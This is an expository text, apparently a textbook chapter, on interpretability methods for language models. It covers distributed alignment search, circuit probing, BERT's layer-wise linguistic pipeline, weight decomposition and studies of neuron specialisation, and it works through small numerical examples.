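Take "The author near the senators" as the base and "The doctors near the senators" as the source. With the invented noun vectors from before, $h_{\text{base}} = (2, 1)$ and $h_{\text{source}} = (-2, -1)$. The number direction, scaled to length one, is $Q = (0.6,\ 0.8)$. The calculation goes as follows:

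$$Q\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}) = 0.6 \times (-4) + 0.8 \times (-2) = -4$$

$$h' = (2, 1) - 4 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (-0.4, -2.2)$$

The result is the vector for "authors", because the exchange copied the plural from "doctors" but not the profession. If the model uses this encoding to choose the verb, it should now continue the base sentence with "are" instead of "is".

Distributed alignment search learns $Q$ from such exchanges. It starts with random directions and keeps the language model frozen. For each pair of sentences it carries out the exchange, lets the model finish its computation, and adjusts $Q$ to raise the probability of the word that should follow:

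$$\min_Q\ -\sum_{(\text{base},\,\text{source})} \log p_{h \leftarrow h'}\,(y_{\text{source}} \mid \text{base})$$

Here $y_{\text{source}}$ is the continuation that fits the source's value ("are" in the example), and the subscript means that the model runs with $h'$ in place of $h$. Unlike a probe, which learns to predict a label from the vector alone, this method learns from the output of the model's later modules.

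To evaluate $Q$, researchers first predict what the model will do if their account of it is right. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of exchanges after which the model gives the predicted answer.

### Comparing ways of choosing a direction

In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared seven ways of choosing a single direction to exchange. They used 29 tasks, nearly all grammatical, and Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They gave each method 400 training pairs per task and tested it on 100 others.

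Their measure is the logarithm of how much the exchange changes the odds between the two continuations. Suppose that the model originally gives "is" a probability of 0.8 and "are" 0.1, and that after the exchange it gives "is" 0.2 and "are" 0.6. The effect is

$$\ln\left(\frac{0.8}{0.1} \times \frac{0.6}{0.2}\right) = \ln 24 \approx 3.2$$

An effect of zero means the exchange changed nothing. For each layer, the researchers took the largest effect at any position in the sentence, then averaged these effects over layers and tasks.

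Distributed alignment search optimises almost exactly this measure, so they added a control, inspired by Hewitt and Liang's random tags, that replaced the two continuations with unrelated words. For a task about gender, for example, "dog" replaced "he" and "give" replaced "she". No trained mechanism should connect gender to these words. Selectivity is the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control.

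| Method | Effect, 410M model | Selectivity, 410M model | Effect, 6.9B model | Selectivity, 6.9B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 10.24 | 3.96 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.69 | 4.20 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between class means | 3.22 | 3.33 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| *k*-means with two clusters | 2.19 | 2.12 | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| Direction of greatest variance | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.81 | 1.50 |
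| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Distributed alignment search has by far the largest effect, but most of its lead disappears in the control, and on the largest model it is less selective than an ordinary probe. Probes do better than the older criticism of them would suggest, because changing vectors along their directions changes the model's behaviour, even though they are not trained on that behaviour.

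Linear discriminant analysis is also a supervised classifier, but its direction works little better than a random one, probably because the best direction for reading a property can be a poor one for changing it. The method divides each entry's class difference by that entry's variance (when the entries are uncorrelated). For example, if one entry differs by 2 between singular and plural with a variance of 4, and another differs by 0.2 with a variance of 0.01, their weights are 0.5 and 20. The method therefore relies almost entirely on the second entry, which separates the classes more cleanly. An exchange along this direction changes the first entry by only about 0.006, so if the next module mainly uses the first entry, the output hardly changes.

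More recent tests go beyond grammar. The MIB benchmark (2025) includes tasks such as finding the variable that records which of four answer options is correct, or whether an addition has a carry. Another task, on facts about places, tests directly for side effects. Swapping in a different continent should change the model's answer about a place's continent but not its answer about the language.

On this benchmark, *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) matched the quality of supervised alignment without a list of correct answers for each exchange. Supervised methods need such a list, which usually comes from a program that solves the task. Muratore and Mathis declare only the possible answers and how an exchange should affect them, and take the targets from the model's own probabilities. The method can therefore find the variable behind the model's mistakes as well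 as its correct answers, which helps in studying what the model uses. They also trained a version that needs no source sentence, and it produced the requested answer in 94.8% of new cases.

### Collateral damage

Performance may drop because the removed directions also carry correlated properties, or because the model needs them for tasks unrelated to the probed property. *Representation in large language models* gives the example of someone who soaks up spilled milk with a map of Toronto. That person uses the map, but not its information about the streets. Similarly, a model can depend on a direction without depending on the property that a probe decodes from it.

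Removing random directions is a useful but lenient control. A random direction usually accounts for little of the variation in the vectors, whereas a direction a researcher chooses may account for a lot. Removing the chosen direction may therefore harm the model's performance more, whatever that direction encodes. A stricter control removes random directions that account for as much variation as the chosen one.

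Elazar and colleagues also tested the removal by giving the correct label back to the model and retraining its output layer. With the 12 part-of-speech tags restored, accuracy on visible words rose from 61.9% to 97.3%. With grammatical relations restored, it reached only 73.8%, so that removal had deleted other information too. This check can make a removal look more selective than it was, because the label may itself help to predict the word. For hidden words, BERT predicted 66.5% correctly with the part-of-speech label restored, compared with 57.0% before any removal.

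Researchers can also test whether the damage is confined to tasks that need the property. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, using models trained on both images and text. They calculated the average difference between a model's vectors for text and for images, and removed that direction while the model solved text-only puzzles. In Chameleon-7B, accuracy on following navigation instructions fell by 27.6 percentage points, while accuracy on evaluating logical expressions rose by 5.6. In a stricter comparison, they also removed other directions that accounted for an equal share of the vectors. Removing the original direction damaged spatial tasks by 15.2 points more than logical ones, whereas removing the matched directions damaged spatial tasks by 1.9 points less.

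Two of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, BAGEL and Janus-Pro, use separate paths for understanding images and generating them. Removing directions taken from the generation path hurt spatial tasks more than logical ones, by 16.8 points in BAGEL and 8.0 points in Janus-Pro. A probe could also decode spatial information from the understanding path, but removing the corresponding direction there harmed the models broadly, as did removing any of the larger sets of directions they tried. They attribute this to the direction's overlap with the dominant components of the vectors, on which much else depends.

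This case shows that a property can be easy to decode even when there is no clean way to intervene on it. The models may still use the spatial information in the understanding path. Zhang and colleagues removed directions derived from the contrast between text and images, and a different set might have isolated the spatial information better.

### Vectors the model never normally produces

Removing number from "author" gives $(0.8, -0.6)$, a point halfway between the singular and the plural. No noun in the example has that vector. The later modules have never received a noun vector that is neither singular nor plural, so their response to one may reveal little about how they process ordinary nouns.

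An exchange can do better, as when it turned "author" into exactly the vector for "authors", but it isn't guaranteed to. Muratore and Mathis cite a 2024 finding by Makelov and colleagues that changing a subspace can alter the output through a pathway unrelated to the property.

Suppose that a vector contains two numbers, $(u, w)$. The first is $+1$ for a singular subject and $-1$ for a plural one, but no later module reads it. The second is always 0 in ordinary sentences, though the next module would favour plural verbs if it were positive and singular verbs if it were negative. The model normally gets the subject's number from elsewhere. Now exchange the direction $(-1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ between a singular base, $(1, 0)$, and a plural source, $(-1, 0)$:

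$$h' = (1, 0) + \sqrt{2} \times \frac{(-1,\ 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

The second component is now 1, so the model switches to a plural verb. The reverse exchange gives $(0, -1)$ and a singular verb. This direction therefore has perfect interchange intervention accuracy as an encoding of grammatical number, although the model never uses it that way. Distributed alignment search is especially likely to find such directions because it searches for whatever produces the desired output.

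The remedy is to exchange $u$ and $w$ separately. Neither exchange has an effect, because the model does not use $u$, and $w$ is 0 in both sentences. The effect appears only when exchanging the combined direction converts a difference in $u$ into a value of $w$ that never occurs naturally. Researchers can also compare the edited vectors with those that the model produces for real sentences. Here $(0, 1)$ is as far from the plural vector as from the singular one, which is a reason to doubt the result.

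### Back-up copies

An intervention can also miss information that the model does use. In Lasri and colleagues' experiment, removing grammatical number at layer 8 lowered performance by 4 points at the subject and had no effect at the hidden verb. BERT still chose the right verb, so it must have kept the information. By that layer, other words probably held copies of it.

Later layers can also rebuild what an intervention removes from an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues removed the 12 part-of-speech tags from any of BERT's first seven layers, a new probe on the following layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy, as long as the words were visible. The procedure had deleted only the linear form of part of speech, and the vectors still contained other information about the word. It would remove nothing at all in case B, where noun gender is stored as the product of two numbers, because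 a linear probe trained on cross-entropy finds no direction that helps to predict the gender.

Intervening in a single layer can miss an effect, so researchers usually intervene in several places at once. Lasri and colleagues found that blocking attention in any single layer had almost no effect, but blocking it across several layers lowered scores by up to 40 points. In Emu3, Zhang and colleagues found two groups of layers where removing the same kind of direction harmed the same tasks by similar amounts, which suggests that the model holds redundant copies of the same information. They therefore intervened in an early layer and the final layer together.

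A null result from a single site supports only the conclusion that the model doesn't need that encoding at that point. Wider interventions reduce this problem but are more likely to disrupt other processing. Circuit probing avoids part of this trade-off by looking for the parameters that compute a property.

### Alignment maps that fit any account

The interventions described so far exchange the part of a vector that lies along a set of directions. To study encodings such as the product of two numbers, a researcher could instead use a nonlinear function to translate the vector into separate variables, exchange one of them, and translate the result back. But in 2025 Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough function can make almost any account of a model appear correct.

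Suppose a model gives "author", "authors", "doctor" and "doctors" four arbitrary vectors with no common direction for number, and has simply memorised which verb follows each. A flexible enough map can send each vector to a pair of labels, such as (singular, author) or (plural, doctor). Exchanging the first labels of "author" and "doctors" turns (singular, author) into (plural, author), which translates back to the model's own vector for "authors". The model then continues with "are", as predicted. Every exchange succeeds because the map has learned which vector belongs to which word, and has thereby created a separate encoding of number that the model itself lacks.

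A linear exchange has to meet a stricter condition. It can land exactly on the right noun's vector every time only if the step from "author" to "authors" equals the step from "doctor" to "doctors". In the original example both steps are $(-2.4, -3.2)$, but with four arbitrary vectors they would almost certainly differ. Muratore and Mathis keep their maps linear for this reason, citing Sutter and colleagues, although linear maps may miss nonlinear encodings.

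Even a search for a single direction can overfit, because a real vector has hundreds or thousands of entries and the researcher trains on only a few hundred pairs. Arora and colleagues found that distributed alignment search produced effects in an untrained Pythia model, which could not have learned any grammar. An untrained copy of the model is therefore as important a control here as it is for a probe. Other controls include testing unrelated output words and sentences whose vocabulary was not used in the search.

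## Tracing a property through the learned modules

Changing a layer's vector can show that a model relies on a property there, but every vector in a transformer is a running total of what many modules have added. To explain how the model processes the property, a researcher also has to find the module that wrote it into the vector and the later modules that read it. The search usually starts with a layer profile, which shows how well a probe predicts the property from each layer.

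### BERT and the classical pipeline

Older language-processing software typically analysed a sentence in stages. It tagged parts of speech, parsed the sentence, found names, worked out who did what to whom (semantic roles), and finally decided which expressions referred to the same thing (coreference). *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reported that BERT's layers follow roughly the same order.

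They probed the 24-layer version of BERT on eight tasks and located each task in two ways. In the first, the probe receives a weighted sum of the vectors from all layers and learns the weights $s_l$ during its own training:

$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{l=0}^{L} s_l\, x^l_i, \qquad \sum_{l=0}^{L} s_l = 1$$

The centre of gravity, $\sum_l l\, s_l$, is the average layer that the probe draws on. In the second, a series of probes receives more and more layers, starting with the static embeddings alone. If $\Delta_l$ is the improvement in score from adding layer $l$, the expected layer is

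$$\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l\,\Delta_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Delta_l}$$

Suppose a probe of a four-layer model scores 89 with the static embeddings alone, then 93, 95, 96 and 96 as layers 1 to 4 are added in turn. The improvements are 4, 2, 1 and 0, so the expected layer is $(4 + 4 + 3)/7 \approx 1.6$. The first 89 points don't count, because the sums start at layer 1. This matters for BERT because a probe on its static embeddings already got 89% of part-of-speech tags right. The position of part of speech in BERT's pipeline therefore describes only the minority of words for which context made a difference.

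Both measures gave the same order for five of the tasks: part of speech, phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles, and coreference. But for many tasks, the largest improvements came in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues' explanation is that shallow statistics are enough to guess many cases in the early layers, while difficult cases need more layers.

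 The question of which layer parses the sentence therefore has no single answer, even for one model and one set of probes.

The order also holds only on average. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "Toronto" as a place. They relabelled it as an organisation, the sports team, only after the semantic roles became clear, so a later stage of the pipeline apparently helped correct an earlier one.

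*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same pipeline in a Dutch model and in multilingual BERT, though the most informative layers were consistently earlier in the multilingual model. Its closer analysis of part of speech cast doubt on whether the pipeline follows a neat order. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) used a probe that accounts for token position, training stage and random seed as well as layer depth. They found regularities stronger than those associated with depth, and argued that layer depth may not be the best way to explain how BERT works.

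A 2025 version of one study, *Echoes of BERT*, reported that modern models also follow the pipeline, with syntax in early layers, entities and semantic roles in the middle, and coreference later. The abstract of the published version, *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2026), no longer makes that claim. The published version covers 25 models, from BERT to Qwen2.5-7B, in six languages, and concentrates on word identity and inflection. Word identity was prominent in early layers and faded with depth. Linear probes could read inflectional features, such as number and tense, throughout the models, and this profile is so nearly flat that it doesn't locate inflection at any particular depth.

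### What a profile leaves open

Even a sharp rise in a profile doesn't identify the module that computed the property. Suppose that one entry of a word's vector is $s + n$, where $s$ is $+1$ for singular and $-1$ for plural, and $n$ is an unrelated value that is equally often $3$ and $-3$. The entry can be 4, 2, −2 or −4, and the best single threshold gets the grammatical number right 75% of the time. Now suppose that an attention head in the next layer copies $n$ from another word and subtracts it. The entry becomes $s$, and the probe's accuracy jumps to 100%, although the head added no information about grammatical number and only removed a value that interfered with the probe.

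It is just as easy to overlook a module that does process the property. If the noun's embedding already indicates its number, a later module can write a second copy in a form that suits the verb without changing the noun's profile. A property can also stay decodable long after the last module that used it, because the residual stream carries old information forward. Li and Subramani found that in models that strongly compress their vectors in the middle layers, changing those vectors became less effective for steering the models, although the probes' accuracy stayed high.

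Looking at individual modules narrows the search. A researcher can probe the output $u$ that a single attention or feedforward block adds, instead of the running total. To test whether a particular later module reads $u$, the researcher can subtract $u$ from that module's input alone and leave every other module's input unchanged. Ignoring normalisation, the test compares

$$\text{FFN}^m(x) \quad \text{with} \quad \text{FFN}^m(x - u)$$

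If the difference is the one expected from the property, this block reads the property from $u$. If nothing changes, the block may still read a copy that another module wrote.

### Words that the embedding table doesn't contain

A language model's embedding table has a row for each token, but many words consist of several tokens. If a model splits "unhappiness" into "un", "happi" and "ness", no row represents the whole word. The early modules have to combine the tokens into a representation of the word, which interpretability researchers call detokenization. They call the store of whole words that the model would need for this an "inner lexicon".

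Suppose a tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "happi" and "ness". In a model that reads from left to right, the vector at "un" cannot depend on the later pieces. The first position that can represent the whole word is "ness", after at least one attention block has added information from the other two pieces. A probe on the static embedding of "ness" would miss most of the word. Averaging the three static embeddings, as many probing studies do, includes all the pieces but loses their order.

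This affects layer profiles too. Tenney and colleagues started from an unordered collection of static token embeddings, so some of the improvement in the first layers may come from assembling words from their tokens, without using the rest of the sentence. A researcher can check this by plotting separate profiles for single-token and multi-token words.

### Information that moves during training

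The second difficulty with the embedding table is that its contents change during training. *learning-dynamics*, a project page on research at Brown University with Jack Merullo, Michael Lepori and Ellie Pavlick, describes linear probes on MultiBERT, a set of BERT models trained from different random seeds. Early in training, the probes could extract syntactic information only from layers 8 to 12. Later they could extract it from layers 4 to 8, and by the end from layers 1 to 3. The researchers call this the push-down effect.

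Named entities moved fastest, followed by phrase boundaries, part of speech and grammatical dependencies. The depth of words in the syntactic tree and the distances between them stayed in deeper layers. *Dual Process Learning* (2024), which uses the same eight linguistic tasks, checked its probing set-up by reproducing earlier results, including those from amnesic probing.

To look for a cause, the researchers trained models on an artificial language of nouns, adjectives and a linking word. A model could work out a word's type from its position relative to the linking word, or memorise the type in the word's embedding. When all words were equally common, the models memorised the types, and information about type appeared in the early layers from the start. When a few words were common and most were rare, as in natural language, this information first appeared in later layers and then moved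 to earlier ones. The researchers attribute this to the rare words, which a model doesn't see often enough to memorise.

They also let some words switch between noun and adjective. Even when only 1% of uses were ambiguous, the models came to rely on context, but they still stored each word's usual type in its embedding. So a contextless probe can succeed on a model that decides the type from context, and fail on an earlier checkpoint of the same model.

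Probes show where a property is decodable at each checkpoint, so they can't establish the project page's claim that later layers teach earlier ones. The embeddings might have acquired the property independently while the later layers went on computing it as before. The falling similarity between the embeddings of Saphra and Lopez's LSTM and those of a tagger doesn't contradict the push-down effect, because similarity can fall while part of speech becomes easier to decode.

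### Circuit probing

Circuit probing looks for the weights that compute a property. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, search inside one attention or feedforward block at a time:

1. **Choose a target variable and label the inputs.** For subject–verb agreement, the variable is the grammatical number of the subject. The inputs are sentence openings such as "the keys to the cabinet", and the researchers examine the block's output at the last word.
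2. **Freeze the model and add a mask.** The mask has one value for each column of the block's weight matrices. The values start out soft, and training pushes them towards 0 (remove) or 1 (keep).
3. **Train the mask to cluster the outputs.** The loss rewards masks under which the block's outputs are similar for inputs with the same label and dissimilar for inputs with different labels. A penalty on the number of columns kept favours small circuits.
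4. **Test the clusters.** The researchers pick one output at random for each label and classify new inputs by the nearer of these examples.
5. **Remove the circuit.** They invert the mask, so that the block runs without the circuit, and check whether the model still chooses the right verb.

The clustering objective is the soft nearest neighbours loss. With $d_{ij}$ for the cosine distance between outputs $i$ and $j$, and $T$ for a scale setting, it has the form

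$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ln \frac{\sum_{j \ne i,\ y_j = y_i} e^{-d_{ij}/T}}{\sum_{k \ne i} e^{-d_{ik}/T}}$$

Take a block with two output units. The first is $+1$ for singular subjects and $-1$ for plural ones, and the second is $+1$ for living things and $-1$ for objects. The four kinds of subject give the outputs $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. With $T = 1$ and grammatical number as the target, the losses are:

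| Units kept | Loss |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.86 |
| First only | 0.24 |
| Second only | 2.24 |

Training would therefore keep the first unit and mask the second. The mask can only switch off parts of the computation that the model already performs, whereas an ordinary probe can learn weights that combine the outputs in new ways. The search can still overfit, because a real block has an enormous number of possible subsets of units.

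Lepori and colleagues first tried circuit probing on small transformers that do arithmetic, where they could work out which variables the model needed. One model learned to compute $a^2 + b$ modulo 113, which requires $a^2$ but not $b^2$. Linear and nonlinear probes still predicted $b^2$ with 100% accuracy, because a probe that can identify $b$ can map it to its square. Circuit probing scored 54.9%, where chance is 50%. Amnesic probing wrongly suggested that the model used $b^2$, because deleting all linear information about $b^2$ also destroyed the identity of $b$, which the model does use.

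The same model memorised its training examples long before it could solve new ones. Its accuracy on new examples rose slowly for 10,000 passes through the data and was nearly perfect by 17,500. Circuit probing for $a^2$ had exceeded 90% before the 10,000th pass, so the circuit seems to have formed before its effect was clear in the model's behaviour. Ordinary probes could read $a^2$ almost from the beginning, again because the identity of $a$ was enough to determine it.

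The main test on language used GPT-2 small. Most of its attention blocks contained a circuit that could separate singular from plural subjects, but removing the circuit had the clearest effect in layer 6, where it substantially weakened the model's preference for the right choice between "is" and "are". This effect held even in sentences with two misleading nouns, although the mask had been fitted to sentences with one. Removing random sets of the same number of neurons from the rest of the block did no harm. Removing layer 6 circuits also impaired the choice between "themselves" and "himself" or "herself", which depends on the number of an earlier noun.

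In GPT-2 medium, circuit probing largely reproduced the result for reflexive pronouns but found no circuit for subject–verb agreement. The model may compute agreement across several blocks, which searching one block at a time could miss. Lepori and colleagues caution that circuit probing can provide evidence that a model performs a computation, but cannot yet show that it doesn't.

Both the clustering test and the removal test are necessary. Removing the supposed circuit for $b^2$ destroyed the arithmetic model's performance, even though the clustering test had shown that this circuit did not compute $b^2$. A drop in performance is therefore not enough to establish what a set of weights computes. The method also can't exchange one value of the variable for another, because researchers don't yet know how several circuits in a block combine into a single output. Interchange interventions on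 the vectors can exchange values, but they don't identify which weights compute the variable.

### Decomposing the weights without a target

Circuit probing needs a hypothesis about the variable. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, start from the weights and work out afterwards what each piece does. They write every weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents, plus a small remainder:

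$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

For an input $x$, a piece outputs $(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c$. It measures how far the input extends along $v_c$ and writes that amount along $u_c$. Infinitely many sums of such pieces give the same matrix, so the training objective has to select a useful one. It favours decompositions in which the model needs as few pieces as possible on each input.

A separate network estimates how much each piece matters at each position, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The training then multiplies each piece by some value between $g_c$ and 1 and checks that the model's predictions barely change. Pieces with $g_c = 0$ must be removable in any combination, because pieces can cancel each other out. If one piece adds 3 to an entry and another subtracts 3, a test that only removed them together might call both unimportant, even though removing just one would shift the entry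 by 3 and show that the model relies on the cancellation. The method therefore tries random combinations and also searches for the ones that change the predictions most.

Braun and colleagues applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They divided its 24 attention and feedforward matrices into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these were ever active, and an average of 205 were needed at each position. They left out the embedding table and the output matrix, so the method doesn't yet cover the step from a static embedding to its stored contents.

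Some pieces have recognisable grammatical roles. In the second layer's attention block, one query piece responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and one key piece responds to words that often precede them, such as "there" and "it". The decomposition also shows how such pieces interact. Leaving out the adjustment for word position, an attention head's score for position $i$ attending to position $j$ is

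$$\sum_{c,\,c'} (v_{Q,c} \cdot x_i)\,(u_{Q,c} \cdot u_{K,c'})\,(v_{K,c'} \cdot x_j)$$

Each term links one query piece to one key piece. The outer factors depend on the two words, and the middle factor is a fixed number that measures how strongly the pieces interact in that head. A researcher can then check whether the score between "is" and "there" comes mainly from the pair of pieces that respond to them. The answer would be close to what tracing aims for, because it specifies what each piece responds to and where the result goes.

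The decomposition is still approximate. When Braun and colleagues scaled each piece by its estimated importance, cross-entropy rose from the original model's 2.71 to 2.99, a level the original model had reached after 9.4% of its training. The search for damaging combinations also exposed weaknesses. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160. Some supposedly unimportant pieces clearly matter in combination, although Braun and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such attacks isn't desirable.

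### How many jobs a neuron has

Neurons, the hidden units of a feedforward block, are a simpler place to divide the network. The block's output is a sum over its neurons:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_k a_k(x)\, w_k$$

The activation $a_k(x)$ depends on the input, and $w_k$ is a fixed vector. If each neuron had one clear function, researchers could trace a property by finding the neurons that respond to it and examining what they write. For years most researchers doubted that neurons were this specialized, because many respond to apparently unrelated inputs. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses each neuron to represent several concepts.

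In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view rested on misread evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

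Much of the difference depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final list of inputs might call them unrelated, but the neuron's training history connects them. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages vary with such judgements and with how many weak activations one includes.

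Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some of its feedforward blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Research agents then wrote short descriptions of what individual neurons do. A judge model given a description could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy contrast. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, which reversed 73% of the recoverable damage.

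In related work published by Anthropic in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons write as well as what activates them (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*). One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to questions about a password-cracking tool and to questions about who wrote a Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards "John", as in John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which would make it easier to match the modules that write a property with those that read it.

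*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For a property with good labels, an ordinary probe may therefore be the better detector, even if a neuron reveals more about the mechanism.

A property can depend on many neurons even if each of them has only one function. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Larger models may therefore have more specialized neurons and still be harder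 to trace.

Other researchers doubt that the neuron results change much. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Tigges and colleagues' measurements address part of Potts's criticism. Hilton's concerns how neurons work together, which a catalogue of single neurons doesn't explain.

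Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with its neurons as with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split vectors into interpretable features. They used this result to trace circuits of neurons that affect the model's output. If the result holds widely, a researcher can study a linguistic property in the model's own units and avoid the errors that a second trained network introduces.

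### Whether architectural parts are functional units

Calling part of a network "the part-of-speech layer" or "the agreement head" implies that the boundaries in the network's design are also boundaries between functions. Nothing in training requires this. To support the assumption, an experiment should show that removing one part impairs one function and spares others, and that removing a different part impairs one of those others and spares the first.

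Lepori and colleagues ran such a test on a small transformer with two arithmetic tasks. Both tasks needed the variable $a$, but only the first needed $b$ and only the second needed $c$ (each as the remainder after a division). Circuit probing found circuits for these variables in the attention block. The table shows the accuracy that remained after the researchers removed each one:

| Circuit removed | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 |
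|---|---|---|
| $a$, found with task 1 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| $a$, found with task 2 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| $b$, needed for task 1 only | 3.2% | 28.1% |
| $c$, needed for task 2 only | 48% | 4.8% |

The model evidently reuses one computation of $a$ for both tasks and keeps $b$ and $c$ partly separate. The separation is far from complete, since removing $b$ also harmed the second task, which does not depend on it. The circuits for $b$ and $c$ differed in only one weight matrix, the only one from which the researchers removed weights. All three variables share an attention block, so the block is too large to be the functional unit. Amnesic probing did not reveal this structure, because deleting any of the variables from the residual stream reduced accuracy on both tasks to below 5%.

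A single attention head may be too small a unit for tracing a property. In Braun and colleagues' model, most pieces of the decomposed query and key matrices have some weight in every head of their layer. They call this weak evidence that the computation is spread across heads, because a piece can have weight in a head without doing anything important there. The method also decomposes the matrices of all the heads together, so its pieces can span heads by default. A stronger test would remove a piece's weights from one head at a time. If a behaviour survived each of these removals but failed when the whole piece was removed, a single head would be the wrong unit for that behaviour.

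Comparing a circuit with random sets of neurons, as in the GPT-2 experiments, can't show that the circuit is dedicated to agreement, because removing neurons that the model needs for everything would also do more damage than removing a random set. The assumption of a dedicated circuit would be doubtful if removing the circuit harmed unrelated predictions, such as the choice between two singular nouns, as much as it harmed agreement. It would also be doubtful if a set of weights spread across several heads or layers separated agreement from other abilities more cleanly than any single head or layer does. If agreement survives the removal, the evidence against the assumption is weaker, because another part of the model may hold a copy.

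Research on larger models suggests a mixture of shared and specialised parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the evidence favours reusable routines over isolated linguistic modules. Models reuse many of the same attention heads in tasks with a similar structure, though a compact set of heads may handle simple agreement. In multilingual models, changing fewer than 1% of the neurons can substantially alter how likely the model is to produce each language. But changing such language-specific neurons did not reliably improve comprehension test scores in languages with little training data, so understanding a language appears to depend on other parts of the model too.
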